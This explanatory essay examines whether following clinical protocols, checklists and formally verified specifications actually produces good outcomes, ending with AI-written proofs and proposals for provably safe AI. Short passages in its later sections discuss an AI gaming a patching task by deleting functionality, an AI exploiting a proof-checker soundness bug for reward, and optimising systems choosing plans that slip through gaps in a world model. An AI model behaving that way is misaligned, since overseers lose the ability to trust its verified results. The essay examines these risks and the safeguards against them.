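Unlike SEP-1, an earlier sepsis protocol was supported by a randomised trial that showed a large benefit. In 2001 Emanuel Rivers and colleagues tested *early goal-directed therapy* in a trial of 263 patients at a hospital in Detroit. For six hours, doctors measured pressure and oxygen through a catheter in a large vein near the heart, and gave fluids, drugs and blood transfusions to bring the readings to set targets. Of the patients given this therapy, 30.5% died in hospital, compared with 46.5% of those given standard care. Because the trial assigned patients at random, confounding by difficulty is unlikely to explain the difference. Hospitals in many countries adopted the protocol.

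Three much larger trials then tested it again: ProCESS in the United States, ARISE mainly in Australia and New Zealand, and ProMISe in England.

| Trial | Patients | Deaths with the protocol | Deaths with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers and colleagues, 2001 (in hospital) | 263 | 30.5% | 46.5% |
| ProCESS, 2014 (within 60 days) | 1,341 | 21.0% | 18.9% |
| ARISE, 2014 (within 90 days) | 1,600 | 18.6% | 18.8% |
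| ProMISe, 2015 (within 90 days) | 1,260 | 29.5% | 29.2% |

In a third ProCESS group, doctors followed a simpler protocol without the special catheter, and 18.2% of patients died. The differences in the later trials could all easily have been due to chance.

The 2001 result may have been partly luck, since the trial was small and took place in one Detroit hospital. But usual care had also changed by 2014, when doctors were finding sepsis earlier and giving antibiotics and fluids before patients entered the trials. In the 2001 trial, patients' oxygen readings averaged about 49% when treatment began, far below the protocol's target of 70%. In the later trials the starting average was about 70%, so many patients had already reached the target before treatment began.

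An inspector in 2014 who found one hospital following the protocol exactly and another ignoring it therefore could not have told from this which had more survivors. A trial shows that a procedure was better than usual care at the time. As usual care improves, the same steps can become redundant even if staff follow them just as faithfully.

### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization (WHO) surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Staff confirm the patient's identity, introduce themselves by name and role, and check that the patient has had any antibiotics they need. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals around the world, comparing 3,733 patients from before it was introduced with 3,955 from after. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%,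 and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

The English health service began a national checklist programme within weeks, and from July 2010 Ontario required its hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) studied 101 hospitals, comparing about 109,000 operations in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with about 106,000 in the three months after. The adjusted risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the adjusted risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

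Lucian Leape, a physician and patient safety pioneer, argued in an editorial published alongside Urbach and colleagues' Ontario paper that a checklist works only if hospitals adapt it to local conditions, train people and involve the whole team. He wanted governments to pay for that work instead of mandating the checklist. Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped run the WHO study, objected to the Ontario study's methods.

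Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) defended their work in a second article, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. They point out that they used the same before-and-after design as the studies that had found large benefits. They also thought those benefits were too large to believe, because halving deaths would be more than the checklist's items could achieve together and more than perfect care could achieve according to earlier estimates of preventable surgical deaths. Several items, such as confirming the patient's identity, had been compulsory for years.

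In the Ontario study, the confidence interval for the odds ratio of death ran from 0.80 to 1.03, which rules out anything close to a halving of deaths but not a reduction of a fifth. If the fall from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it amounted to about 64 lives in three months, a large benefit from a checklist. Reliably detecting a fall of that size would have taken roughly 290,000 operations in each period, nearly three times as many as the study had. No single hospital had a significant fall in deaths, but this is weak evidence against a benefit, since the average hospital had only about eight deaths in each period.

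Leape's explanation is harder to test because the compliance figures show so little about how teams used the checklist. In the first half of 2013, almost all of Ontario's 97 large community hospitals reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations. Someone in the operating room, often a nurse, recorded whether the team had completed it. The record would be the same whether the team stopped and talked or someone ticked the boxes while the surgeon scrubbed, so it can't be used to identify the hospitals that used the checklist as intended. But if defenders of the checklist attribute every null result to half-hearted use, no result could count as evidence against it.

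Comparing operations with and without a completed checklist is also confounded by difficulty. Urbach and colleagues note that surgical teams are most likely to omit the checklist in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die. At one Dutch hospital, Wilton van Klei and colleagues (2012) found that the odds of death were 56% lower when staff had completed the whole checklist, but no lower when they had completed only part of it. The more likely explanation is that teams finish the checklist when nothing is going wrong, though it is possible that the last few items save lives.

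Later studies generally suggest a benefit, though rarely a large one. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024) counts 12 of 13 studies as showing fewer deaths, but some of those 12 results, such as Ontario's, could be due to chance. Across 28 European countries, patients who had a checklist had 29% lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for their own risks and for differences between hospitals. In Chile, deaths fell from 0.82% to 0.65% among 29,250 matched pairs of patients. In Auckland, patients spent on average one more day alive and out of hospital in the 90 days after surgery, but outcomes had been improving before the checklist was introduced.

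In a randomised trial in Norway, Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two hospitals in random order, so that departments still waiting could serve as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which was not statistically significant. The staff could not be blind to the change, and the trial covered only two hospitals rather than a whole province. Even so, it is better evidence that a carefully introduced checklist can prevent harm than any before-and-after study.

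### Coaching birth attendants in India

The WHO also has a checklist for childbirth, which covers 28 practices, from washing hands to starting breastfeeding. The BetterBirth trial tested it in Uttar Pradesh, India, where 60 health facilities received eight months of coaching in its use and 60 similar ones did not. *Outcomes of a Coaching-Based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist Program in India* (2017) gives the results for 157,145 mothers and their babies. Independent observers watched a sample of births at 30 of the facilities. Two months after the coaching began, attendants in the coached facilities carried out 72.8% of 18 essential practices, compared with 41.7% in the others. At 12 months, after the coaching had ended, the figures were 61.7% and 43.9%.

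The trial measured how often, within seven days of a birth, the baby died or the mother died or had severe complications. This happened in 15.1% of births in the coached facilities and 15.3% in the others (relative risk 0.99, confidence interval 0.83 to 1.18). The large improvement in process produced no detectable improvement in outcome. Because facilities were randomly assigned to coaching, harder cases in the coached facilities are unlikely to explain this result.

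Semrau, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?*, then analysed 3,274 of the observed births, regardless of who had received coaching. Each additional practice followed, out of 13 that apply to every birth, was associated with 18% lower odds of stillbirth or death within a week. If the practices themselves were responsible, the trial should have found a clear benefit. Even at 12 months, the gap of 18 percentage points in adherence equals about two of the 13 practices, which would cut the odds of death by about a third (0.82² ≈ 0.67).

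The most likely reason for the mismatch, which Semrau and colleagues consider a strong possibility, is that well-run facilities both carry out more practices and lose fewer babies. If so, coaching raised the number of practices without changing whatever else made those facilities good, and adherence failed as a surrogate for survival, much as Prentice had warned. The outcome can also determine whether staff carry out a practice. Among live births, 61.5 of every 1,000 babies who were not weighed died within a week, compared with 20.7 of every 1,000 who were. The rates differ because staff seldom weigh babies who have just died, not because weighing saves lives.

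Carrying out a practice was also not always enough to prevent a death. Measuring a woman's blood pressure helps her only if the attendant recognises a dangerous reading and then treats her or sends her to a hospital that can. Attendants measured blood pressure in 37% of the observed births. They gave magnesium sulphate, which prevents the seizures that very high blood pressure can cause in pregnancy, in 7 births out of 3,274. The observers recorded whether a practice happened, but not whether it was done well. Half the women gave birth within about two hours of arriving, which left little time to act on a warning sign.

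More coaching would probably not have been enough to improve health. Barnhart, Spiegelman and colleagues (2020), in *Coaching Intensity, Adherence to Essential Birth Practices, and Health Outcomes*, found that more frequent coaching in BetterBirth was associated with higher adherence but not with better health. Semrau and colleagues suggest that the benefit may appear only when attendants carry out more than 85% of the practices. Attendants did so in fewer than a fifth of the observed births. The trial cannot rule out this explanation because average adherence in the coached facilities never reached that level.

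### Fewer stillbirths when someone was watching

*The World Health Organization Safe Childbirth Checklist on Essential Birth Practices* (Kaplan, Delaney and colleagues, February 2026) pooled BetterBirth with two smaller randomised trials from Indonesia and Pakistan. Across all 169,511 births, more than 90% of them from India, deaths did not differ between facilities with the checklist and those without. But in the facilities and months when observers were recording births, there were 9.8 fewer stillbirths per 1,000 births where staff had the checklist (interval 1.1 to 18.5).

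One interpretation is that the checklist works when people actually use it, and that the full sample diluted the effect by including places where they didn't. Kaplan and colleagues favour this view and warn against reading too much into the overall null result. Observers also attended births in facilities without the checklist, so their presence alone does not explain the difference. But observation and coaching together could still explain it, if attendants who had learned what the observers were looking for tried harder while being watched.

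The subset is weak evidence. It comes from about 50 facilities, which were selected by region in India and for having enough births in Indonesia and Pakistan. A fall of 9.8 stillbirths per 1,000 births is also suspiciously large. The facilities averaged about 16 per 1,000 before the trials, so the checklist would have prevented roughly 60% of them. Many of the practices that improved most, such as taking the baby's temperature and starting breastfeeding, happen after the birth and cannot prevent a stillbirth.

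The figures are also hard to reconcile. Perinatal deaths consist of stillbirths and deaths in the first days of life. In the observed subset, stillbirths were lower by 9.8 per 1,000 and early deaths by 1.3, yet the estimate for all perinatal deaths was only 2.6 lower, with an interval from 13.9 fewer to 8.6 more. The estimates may rest on different sets of births, or the registers may have been inaccurate. The fall in stillbirths is a good reason to run a trial designed to test whether checklists used under observation save babies, but it is weak evidence that they do until such a trial finds the same thing. Another randomised trial is under way in several countries in sub-Saharan Africa.

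### Central-line infections

The best-known success of a clinical protocol is in preventing infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors put into a large vein to give drugs or take measurements. Bacteria from the skin can travel along the tube into the blood. In Michigan, Peter Pronovost and colleagues asked intensive care units to follow five steps: wash hands, cover the patient and staff with sterile barriers, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible, and remove lines as soon as patients no longer need them. Nurses were to stop a doctor who skipped a step, and each unit regularly received its own infection figures.

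Pronovost and colleagues (2006) reported that the average infection rate across 103 units fell from 7.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, though a small unit can easily record no infections for a few months by chance.

The Michigan study had no comparison group, so infections might have fallen without the programme. Jill Marsteller and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 45 American units to start the same programme at once or later. Infections fell from 4.48 to 1.33 per 1,000 catheter-days in the units that started at once, and from 2.71 to 2.16 in the others. Some of the larger fall could be a return to normal after a bad period, but that would not explain why the units that started at once ended with the lower rate.

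England then tried to repeat Michigan's success with a programme in more than 200 intensive care units. Julian Bion and colleagues (2013) found that infections in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days over 20 months. But units joined in stages, and the rate did not fall any faster once a unit had joined. Infections that patients already had when they reached intensive care fell at the same time, and the programme could hardly have prevented those. The researchers concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider decline in hospital infections, which the government had been trying to reduce for years.

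This result doesn't show that handwashing is ineffective, because many English units were already doing much of what the programme recommended. The programme therefore had less to add, as with early goal-directed therapy by 2014. Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues, who observed units in the programme, also found that the units counted infections in different ways. A unit that takes fewer blood samples will find fewer infections. An outcome measure therefore also depends on how well staff follow the procedure for collecting the data.

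### How far the step is from the result

These results differ so much partly because the steps that hospitals record vary in how much must happen afterwards to produce the outcome the hospital wants.

| Protocol | A typical step | What still has to happen | Result that researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central-line programme | Clean the skin with chlorhexidine | Almost nothing | Infection of the blood |
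| SEP-1 | Measure lactate | Doctors act on the reading, and the treatment works | Death |
| Surgical checklist | Introduce the team by name | Someone speaks up about a problem, and the team fixes it | Complications or death |
| Childbirth checklist | Measure the mother's blood pressure | Staff recognise the danger, have the drug or an ambulance, and act in time | Death or severe complications |

Some invented figures illustrate how quickly a benefit shrinks when it depends on several steps in a row. Suppose coaching gets attendants to measure blood pressure in an extra 40% of births. If 3% of those women have a dangerous reading, 20% of them then receive the right treatment, and the treatment saves the baby in 10% of those cases, the coaching saves 0.24 babies per 1,000 births (1,000 × 0.4 × 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.1). About 50 babies per 1,000 died among the births that observers watched in Uttar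 Pradesh, so deaths would fall by about half of 1%, which is too little for a trial of any realistic size to detect. Now suppose a programme gets staff to insert an extra 40% of central lines correctly, and that correct insertion prevents two-thirds of infections. Infections would fall by about 27%, which a trial in a few dozen units could detect.

The comparison is slightly unfair because infection is an intermediate outcome. The Michigan programme's effect would have been harder to see if researchers had judged it only by deaths. SEP-1 might look better if they judged it by how soon patients received antibiotics.

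How directly a step affects the result only partly explains whether following a protocol helps patients. Antibiotics act directly on the cause of sepsis, but late antibiotics were the first recorded failure in only 16.5% of the non-compliant cases that Rhee and colleagues examined, so hospitals would often raise their SEP-1 scores by improving some other step. The steps in England's programme affected the result as directly as those in Michigan's, but the programme added little detectable improvement because staff had less left to change.

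A hospital can often track something closer to the patient's outcome by recording a later step in care. For example, it could count how many women with dangerously high blood pressure receive magnesium sulphate, rather than how many women have their blood pressure measured. These figures are harder to collect, because a small clinic may see only a few such women a year and someone has to find out which women needed the drug. But attendants could not raise the score just by taking more readings.

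## What does a machine-checked proof guarantee?

In the childbirth trials, an attendant could measure blood pressure correctly and the baby could still die, because many later steps also had to go right. Software engineers can sometimes remove that kind of uncertainty. In *formal verification*, they state exactly what a program must do and then prove mathematically that it does so for every possible input.

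A machine-checked proof shows that a program meets its *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do. The proof is a chain of logical steps, and a separate piece of software, the proof checker, confirms that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding it takes great ingenuity, so the checker can be fairly simple. Proof assistants such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Lean all rely on a small core, or *kernel*, to check every step (Yao, 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*).

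Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and writes this specification:

output[i] ≤ output[j] whenever position i comes before position j

One simple method of sorting numbers takes them one at a time and inserts each into a new list, just before the first larger number, or at the end if there is none. The new list starts empty, so it starts in order. Each insertion keeps it in order, so the output is in order however long the input is. Testing could never establish this, since there are more than 10⁹⁶ different lists of just ten 32-bit numbers.

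But a function that ignores its input and returns an empty list also meets this specification, and a proof checker would accept the proof. The programmer has to add that the output must contain the same elements as the input. Even this needs care. If it means only that every number in one list appears somewhere in the other, the function could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The condition that works is

count(v, output) = count(v, input) for every number v

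Together, the two conditions allow only one correct output for each input, but they don't limit how long the function takes or how much memory it uses.

A checked proof guarantees that a program meets its specification, provided that everything the proof relies on is correct. Engineers call this the *trusted computing base*, and it usually includes the specification, the proof checker, the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions, and any assumptions about the operating system and hardware.

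A perfect checker cannot compensate for a weak specification. Suppose 300 of 1,000 programs have a bug that would matter to users, and the specification rules out 200 of those programs. If every program that meets the specification gets a proof, 800 programs will have one, and 700 of these (about 88%) will be free of such bugs.

### Where verified software fails

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, so the service survives if one of them crashes. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are hard to program correctly. The researchers read the code, tested the systems with lost, duplicated and reordered network messages, and found 16 bugs.

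| Part of the system | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (unverified code that connects the verified code to the network and disk) | 11 | Verdi's server assumed that each request would arrive in one piece, and crashed when one did not |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a Chapar test program could never fail, because it tested something already known to be true |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that the program had passed |
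| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The researchers searched specifically for protocol bugs in the verified systems and found none in more than eight months of work. They also sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used, unverified distributed systems and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each. The unverified systems do much more and have far more users to report bugs, so the counts are not directly comparable. There is still good reason to expect verified code to be more reliable, because it can break its specification only if the developers make a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or tools that hides it.

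One of the 11 shim-layer bugs is a borderline case. When one copy of the data fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function generated from Verdi's verified code ran out of memory and crashed the server. The function would have produced the right answer with unlimited memory, and the proof did not cover memory use.

The other specification bug was in IronFleet. The researchers changed seven lines of the program to disable the code that stops the system from carrying out the same request twice. The altered program still passed verification, although a payment application that relied on it could have charged a customer twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known the specification did not cover this and did not consider it a bug. Experts can disagree about what a specification should guarantee, so an ordinary user who hears that a system is "verified" is unlikely to know what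 its developers have proved.

Compilers are a better test of how much verification helps, because researchers can run the same experiment on verified and unverified ones. Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011) wrote a program that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, and if the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. According to Fonseca and colleagues, this testing found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 bugs in CompCert, whose developers had proved that its translation preserves a program's meaning.

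The location of CompCert's bugs is more informative than their number. Yang and colleagues found wrong translations in the part of CompCert that reads in the program, which was unverified at the time, and a missing limit on the size of a number in an instruction in CompCert's model of one processor. They found no wrong translations in the verified optimising stages after about six years of computer time, although the other compilers had many bugs in their optimising stages.

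A correct proof can also cover the wrong property. When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a new encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues proved that this "handshake" keeps the key secret. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the encryption without learning the key.

The phone starts using the key when it receives the third message, and then sends the fourth. An attacker who blocks the fourth message causes the router to send the third again. The phone then installs the same key a second time and resets its packet counter. Wi-Fi encryption combines each message P with a stream of bits K that depends on the key and the counter, so after the reset the phone uses the same stream for two different messages. The attacker can combine the two encrypted messages to cancel it out:

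(P₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ K) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

Here ⊕ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. An attacker who can guess one message, such as a standard web request, can then read the other.

The proof by He and colleagues was written by hand, but a proof checker would not have helped, because no step was wrong. Their model did not cover how often a phone may install a key. Manufacturers fixed the flaw by making devices refuse to reinstall a key already in use. In 2020, Cas Cremers and colleagues proved the patched protocol secure in a more detailed model that includes key installation.

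### Two old arguments against program proofs

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that program proofs could not earn the trust people place in mathematics. In their view, mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read its proof, explained it to students, simplified it and used it in other work, and would probably have noticed a serious error. They argued that a proof of a program's correctness is too long and dull for anyone to do this. They also thought that the specification of a real program would be about as long and complicated as the program, and that both would keep changing.

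The usual reply is that a checker examines every step, however tedious the proof. The checker goes through the social process they described, because thousands of people use it and try to break it, and everyone who relies on it benefits from that scrutiny. Computer proofs have also become part of mathematics. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem using computer calculations too long to check by hand. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) calls Georges Gonthier's Rocq version of the proof, about 60,000 lines long, a landmark.

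AI has weakened their argument further. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) says engineers are now excited about verification partly because AI agents write programs that people do not fully understand. In 1979 the alternative to a proof that nobody would read was a program that its author understood, but now it is often a program that nobody has read either. The point about specifications still holds, because a checker cannot establish whether a specification captures what people want.

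The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof can establish facts about an abstract machine that obeys stated rules, but a real computer is a physical object whose memory can fail or overheat. Any statement about what it will do is therefore a scientific prediction, which no proof can make certain. Ten computer scientists protested in a letter that Fetzer had misrepresented their field, because people who verify programs did not claim that proofs could provide this certainty. The logician Jon Barwise pointed out that the objection applies equally to any use of mathematics in the physical world. An engineer's calculations for a bridge, for example, also describe a model of the steel.

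Fetzer was right about what a proof can establish, but the bugs in verified systems suggest that failing hardware is a minor part of the problem. Verdi's developers assumed that requests arrive in one piece, and Chapar's developers assumed that the network never loses or repeats a message. Ordinary testing can expose such assumptions. Fonseca and colleagues built a test suite that detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found.

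### Proofs as certificates

A proof can also let people use a program safely without trusting its author. In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee developed *proof-carrying code*, in which the supplier of a program attaches a proof that it is safe to run. The receiving computer works out what must be true for the program to be safe and checks that the proof establishes this. If someone alters the program on the way, the computer rejects it unless the proof still holds for it, in which case the altered program is also safe.

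The proof is a *certificate*, meaning evidence that others can check without trusting whoever produced it. Merenstein's chart note was useful only to a jury that believed he had written it honestly. A certificate is equally good evidence even if a careless programmer or a criminal supplied it, so for the property it covers, nobody needs to ask whether the author followed a sound procedure.

Linux, the operating system on most servers, now has experimental systems of this kind. Users can load small programs into the core of Linux (also called the kernel), for example to inspect network traffic, and a built-in analyser first checks that they are safe. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example in which the analyser is too cautious. A program writes one record at the start of an 800-byte area of memory and then a second record in whatever space is left. If the first record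 takes u bytes, the second starts at byte u and can take at most 800 − u bytes, so it ends no later than

u + (800 − u) = 800

The analyser tracks only a range for each quantity. It calculates that the starting point and the length are each between 0 and 800, so the record might end at byte 1,600, and it rejects a safe program. The user can then supply a 33-step, 852-byte certificate proving that the end point is never above 800. Software outside the kernel does the difficult work of finding the proof, and the kernel only checks it.

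The guarantee now depends entirely on the checker, which is about 5,000 lines of code in one of these systems. When Cai and colleagues tried to verify it, they found 13 bugs. Some of its algebraic rules were wrong, and for some proof steps the checker accepted the user's conclusion without checking anything. They showed that an attacker could forge a certificate and get an unsafe program into the kernel.

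Their replacement, Keel, comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the condition the kernel requires is true. In their tests, Keel rejected the forged certificates and accepted every certificate that the old checker had rightly accepted, plus 16 valid ones that the old checker had rejected. It also ran 1.3 times as fast overall. Users must still trust the part of Linux that determines what the certificate must prove, the C compiler, and the researchers' model of how C behaves.

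### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, formal verification took too much labor for most projects. Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

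Writing 123 specifications by hand would have taken a long time, so the companies used existing *fuzz tests*, which are short programs that feed random data to a library to see whether it crashes. For each of 239 such tests, software generated the statement that the test program ends normally, without memory errors, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and Rocq checked it. A fuzz test can try billions of inputs and still miss one that triggers a bug, and some of the hundreds of bugs that Claude found appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

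When Claude found a bug, it patched the library and proved the patched version safe. It could have gamed this task by removing functionality, because a program that does nothing never crashes. The companies therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and audited every patch.

Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) object in *Pre-QED* that these proofs cover the tests and not the libraries. They constructed a small library that reads data in chunks, with a fuzz test that opens a file, reads once and closes it. The test cannot crash on any input, so it would get a proof. But before each read, the library wrongly compares the requested length with the total length of the data instead of the length that remains. If a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte file and then asks for 40 more, the library copies all 40, including 16 bytes of memory beyond the end of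 the data. Errors of this kind can expose passwords or keys.

Lim and colleagues invented the example, so it shows that a library with a proof can have a serious bug, but not how many of the 123 do. They propose longer test programs that use the input to choose any permitted sequence of calls, so that a proof would cover every program that uses the library correctly. They wrote such programs for 29 libraries and released them as challenges. These proofs are harder because they must cover sequences of any length and any state the library keeps between calls.

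A library also has to do more than avoid crashing. Some of the original tests check for more, for example that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the same file. But a compressor that left every file unchanged would pass that test.

The project also measured how closely a specification matches the software it describes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how standard Python behaves. The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, leaving about 850 mismatches. These were known edge cases, but the test would also have exposed unknown ones.

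### Proving the wrong theorem

Mistakes in a mathematical proof can be hard to find. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b, c and n satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof of it in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a serious gap, and he needed about another year to repair it. In 2026 Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. By Anthropic's account, this took 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean, with little human guidance.

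A reader can know that the theorem is true without reading the 13 million lines, but has to know that Lean accepted the proof, which assumptions it used and what statement it proved. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a program confirmed that its statement matches the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. Checking that Lean accepts the proof takes a powerful computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, reports that its author ran out of memory and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores from Anthropic.

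The post also shows how easily someone can get the statement wrong:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, so the mistake would be noticed. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If someone accidentally added a condition that no numbers can meet, the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a proof of a few lines.

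In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. (45% of 722 is about 325, which doesn't quite match the 290.) One of these papers gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, so the 13% measures how often a reader would be wrong to assume it did, not how often the model misstated a theorem it was trying to formalise.

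OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that proof checking works. If papers with and without code were equally likely to contain errors, all three would still come from the 55% without code 17% of the time (0.55³). The three also had the same kind of mistake, so they may count as little more than one case.

People misstate theorems too. Azim Ospanov and colleagues (2025) studied miniF2F, a set of competition problems that people had translated into Lean and that researchers had used for years to test AI provers. They compared the formal and ordinary-language versions and found discrepancies in more than half of the problems, even though the statements are only a few lines long. Some discrepancies were small and others serious, and few people had reason to read the test set closely, so the rate should be much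 lower for important theorems.

Some statements are far longer. In 2026 the company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of a large branch of algebra. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and the Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. The post's best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition were wrong, the list would probably be missing a group, and the theorem would be false. This evidence is weaker against a mistake that makes the list too long, because a theorem that every such group is on the list remains true if the list also includes things that don't belong.

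*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) is optimistic about AI but warns that formalising everything as fast as possible could do lasting damage. Correcting a faulty definition may mean repairing every later proof that uses it.

The checker can also be wrong. In August 2026, Lean's developers published an account of a *soundness bug* in its kernel, a flaw that could allow Lean to accept a proof of something false. An AI rewarded for accepted proofs has a reason to exploit such a bug. Mathematicians can guard against this by running the same proof through a second checker written by different people, because a forged proof would have to exploit a flaw in both.

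A simpler failure is to skip the check. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) alleges that Cryspen's formal specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers, computed a different function from the published standard. It also alleges that the checker was set to accept, without checking, the proof that the program matched the specification, while a status page listed that part as verified. This is Symbolic Software's side of a public dispute with Cryspen. But anyone can test an allegation like this by running the checker with no exemptions, whereas a veteran has no similar way to test the Board's accuracy rate.

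To find weak specifications, Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables parts of a program at random and runs the verification again. If the program still passes, the specification does not require the missing part. This test would expose a sorting specification that accepts a function that returns an empty list. Engineers can also use the proof assistant to list the definitions a theorem depends on, so that people know what to read. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes this approach for a small operating system kernel that AI agents verified in 102 days. The agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of Rocq. People don't need to trust most of it, as long as the main theorem states the right property.

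Now that AI can write the proofs, most of the remaining human work is deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make this argument in *The proof is in the spec* on behalf of a company that sells verification, and Lim and colleagues make it in their criticism of Anthropic's project. In Yao's tests, GPT-5.4 produced verified code for 95% of 423 specifications, but people had supplied those specifications.

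### Could anyone prove that an AI system is safe?

Some researchers want to extend this method from programs to the behaviour of AI systems in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that developers build an AI system together with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

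Suppose an AI system controls a diabetic patient's insulin pump. The world model would be a set of equations for how insulin, food and exercise change blood sugar, and the specification would require that blood sugar not fall dangerously low. Before each dose, the system would have to supply a proof that the dose is safe according to the equations. As with proof-carrying code, nobody would need to understand how the AI chose the dose. This matters because nobody can yet tell what a large model will do by examining its billions of parameters.

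The weakness is that the equations could be wrong. Suppose the proof limits the risk of a dangerous low to one in a million per year, but there is a 2% chance that the equations leave out something important, such as the effect of alcohol, and that the risk would then be 10%. The overall risk is

0.98 × 0.000001 + 0.02 × 0.1 ≈ 0.002

or about one in 500. Improving the proof to one in a billion would make almost no difference, because nearly all the risk comes from errors in the model.

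*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* compares guaranteed safe AI with the models structural engineers use to estimate how much load a bridge can bear. Engineers leave a wide margin for error and do not treat the calculation as a guarantee, whereas supporters of guaranteed safe AI hope for much stronger assurances. Steel is also far easier to model than the AI risks people worry about most, such as a system manipulating its users or helping someone make a biological weapon. No one has equations for how a person will respond to a conversation, or a precise definition of manipulation.

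An AI system that searches for effective plans could make errors in the model more harmful. Suppose 1 in 1,000 possible plans looks safe only because the model omits something. A system that picked a safe-looking plan at random would rarely choose one of these. But a system that searched for the best plan might choose them frequently, because the easiest way to reach a goal is often to cut a corner that the model doesn't penalise. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor similarly put all his effort into punctuality when the homeowner paid for nothing else.

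Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate some of this. A developer could require the proof to hold for a range of plausible models, and monitor the system so that a simpler and safer controller takes over if events differ from the predictions. Both would help with the insulin pump, which could stop and sound an alarm if blood sugar fell faster than any of the models allowed. They would help less when harm is sudden or takes years to appear, or when there is no safe state to return to. Supporters can also fairly reply that the usual alternative, testing a system on a sample of situations and hoping the rest are similar, involves just as many assumptions but leaves them unstated.

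A proof checker can confirm the proofs that AI now writes, but people would have to compare AI-written world models with the world itself. Mathematicians have not yet carefully checked the 5,600 lines that define finite simple groups, and a useful model of a city's power grid or a patient's body would probably be longer and contain facts that nobody knows exactly.

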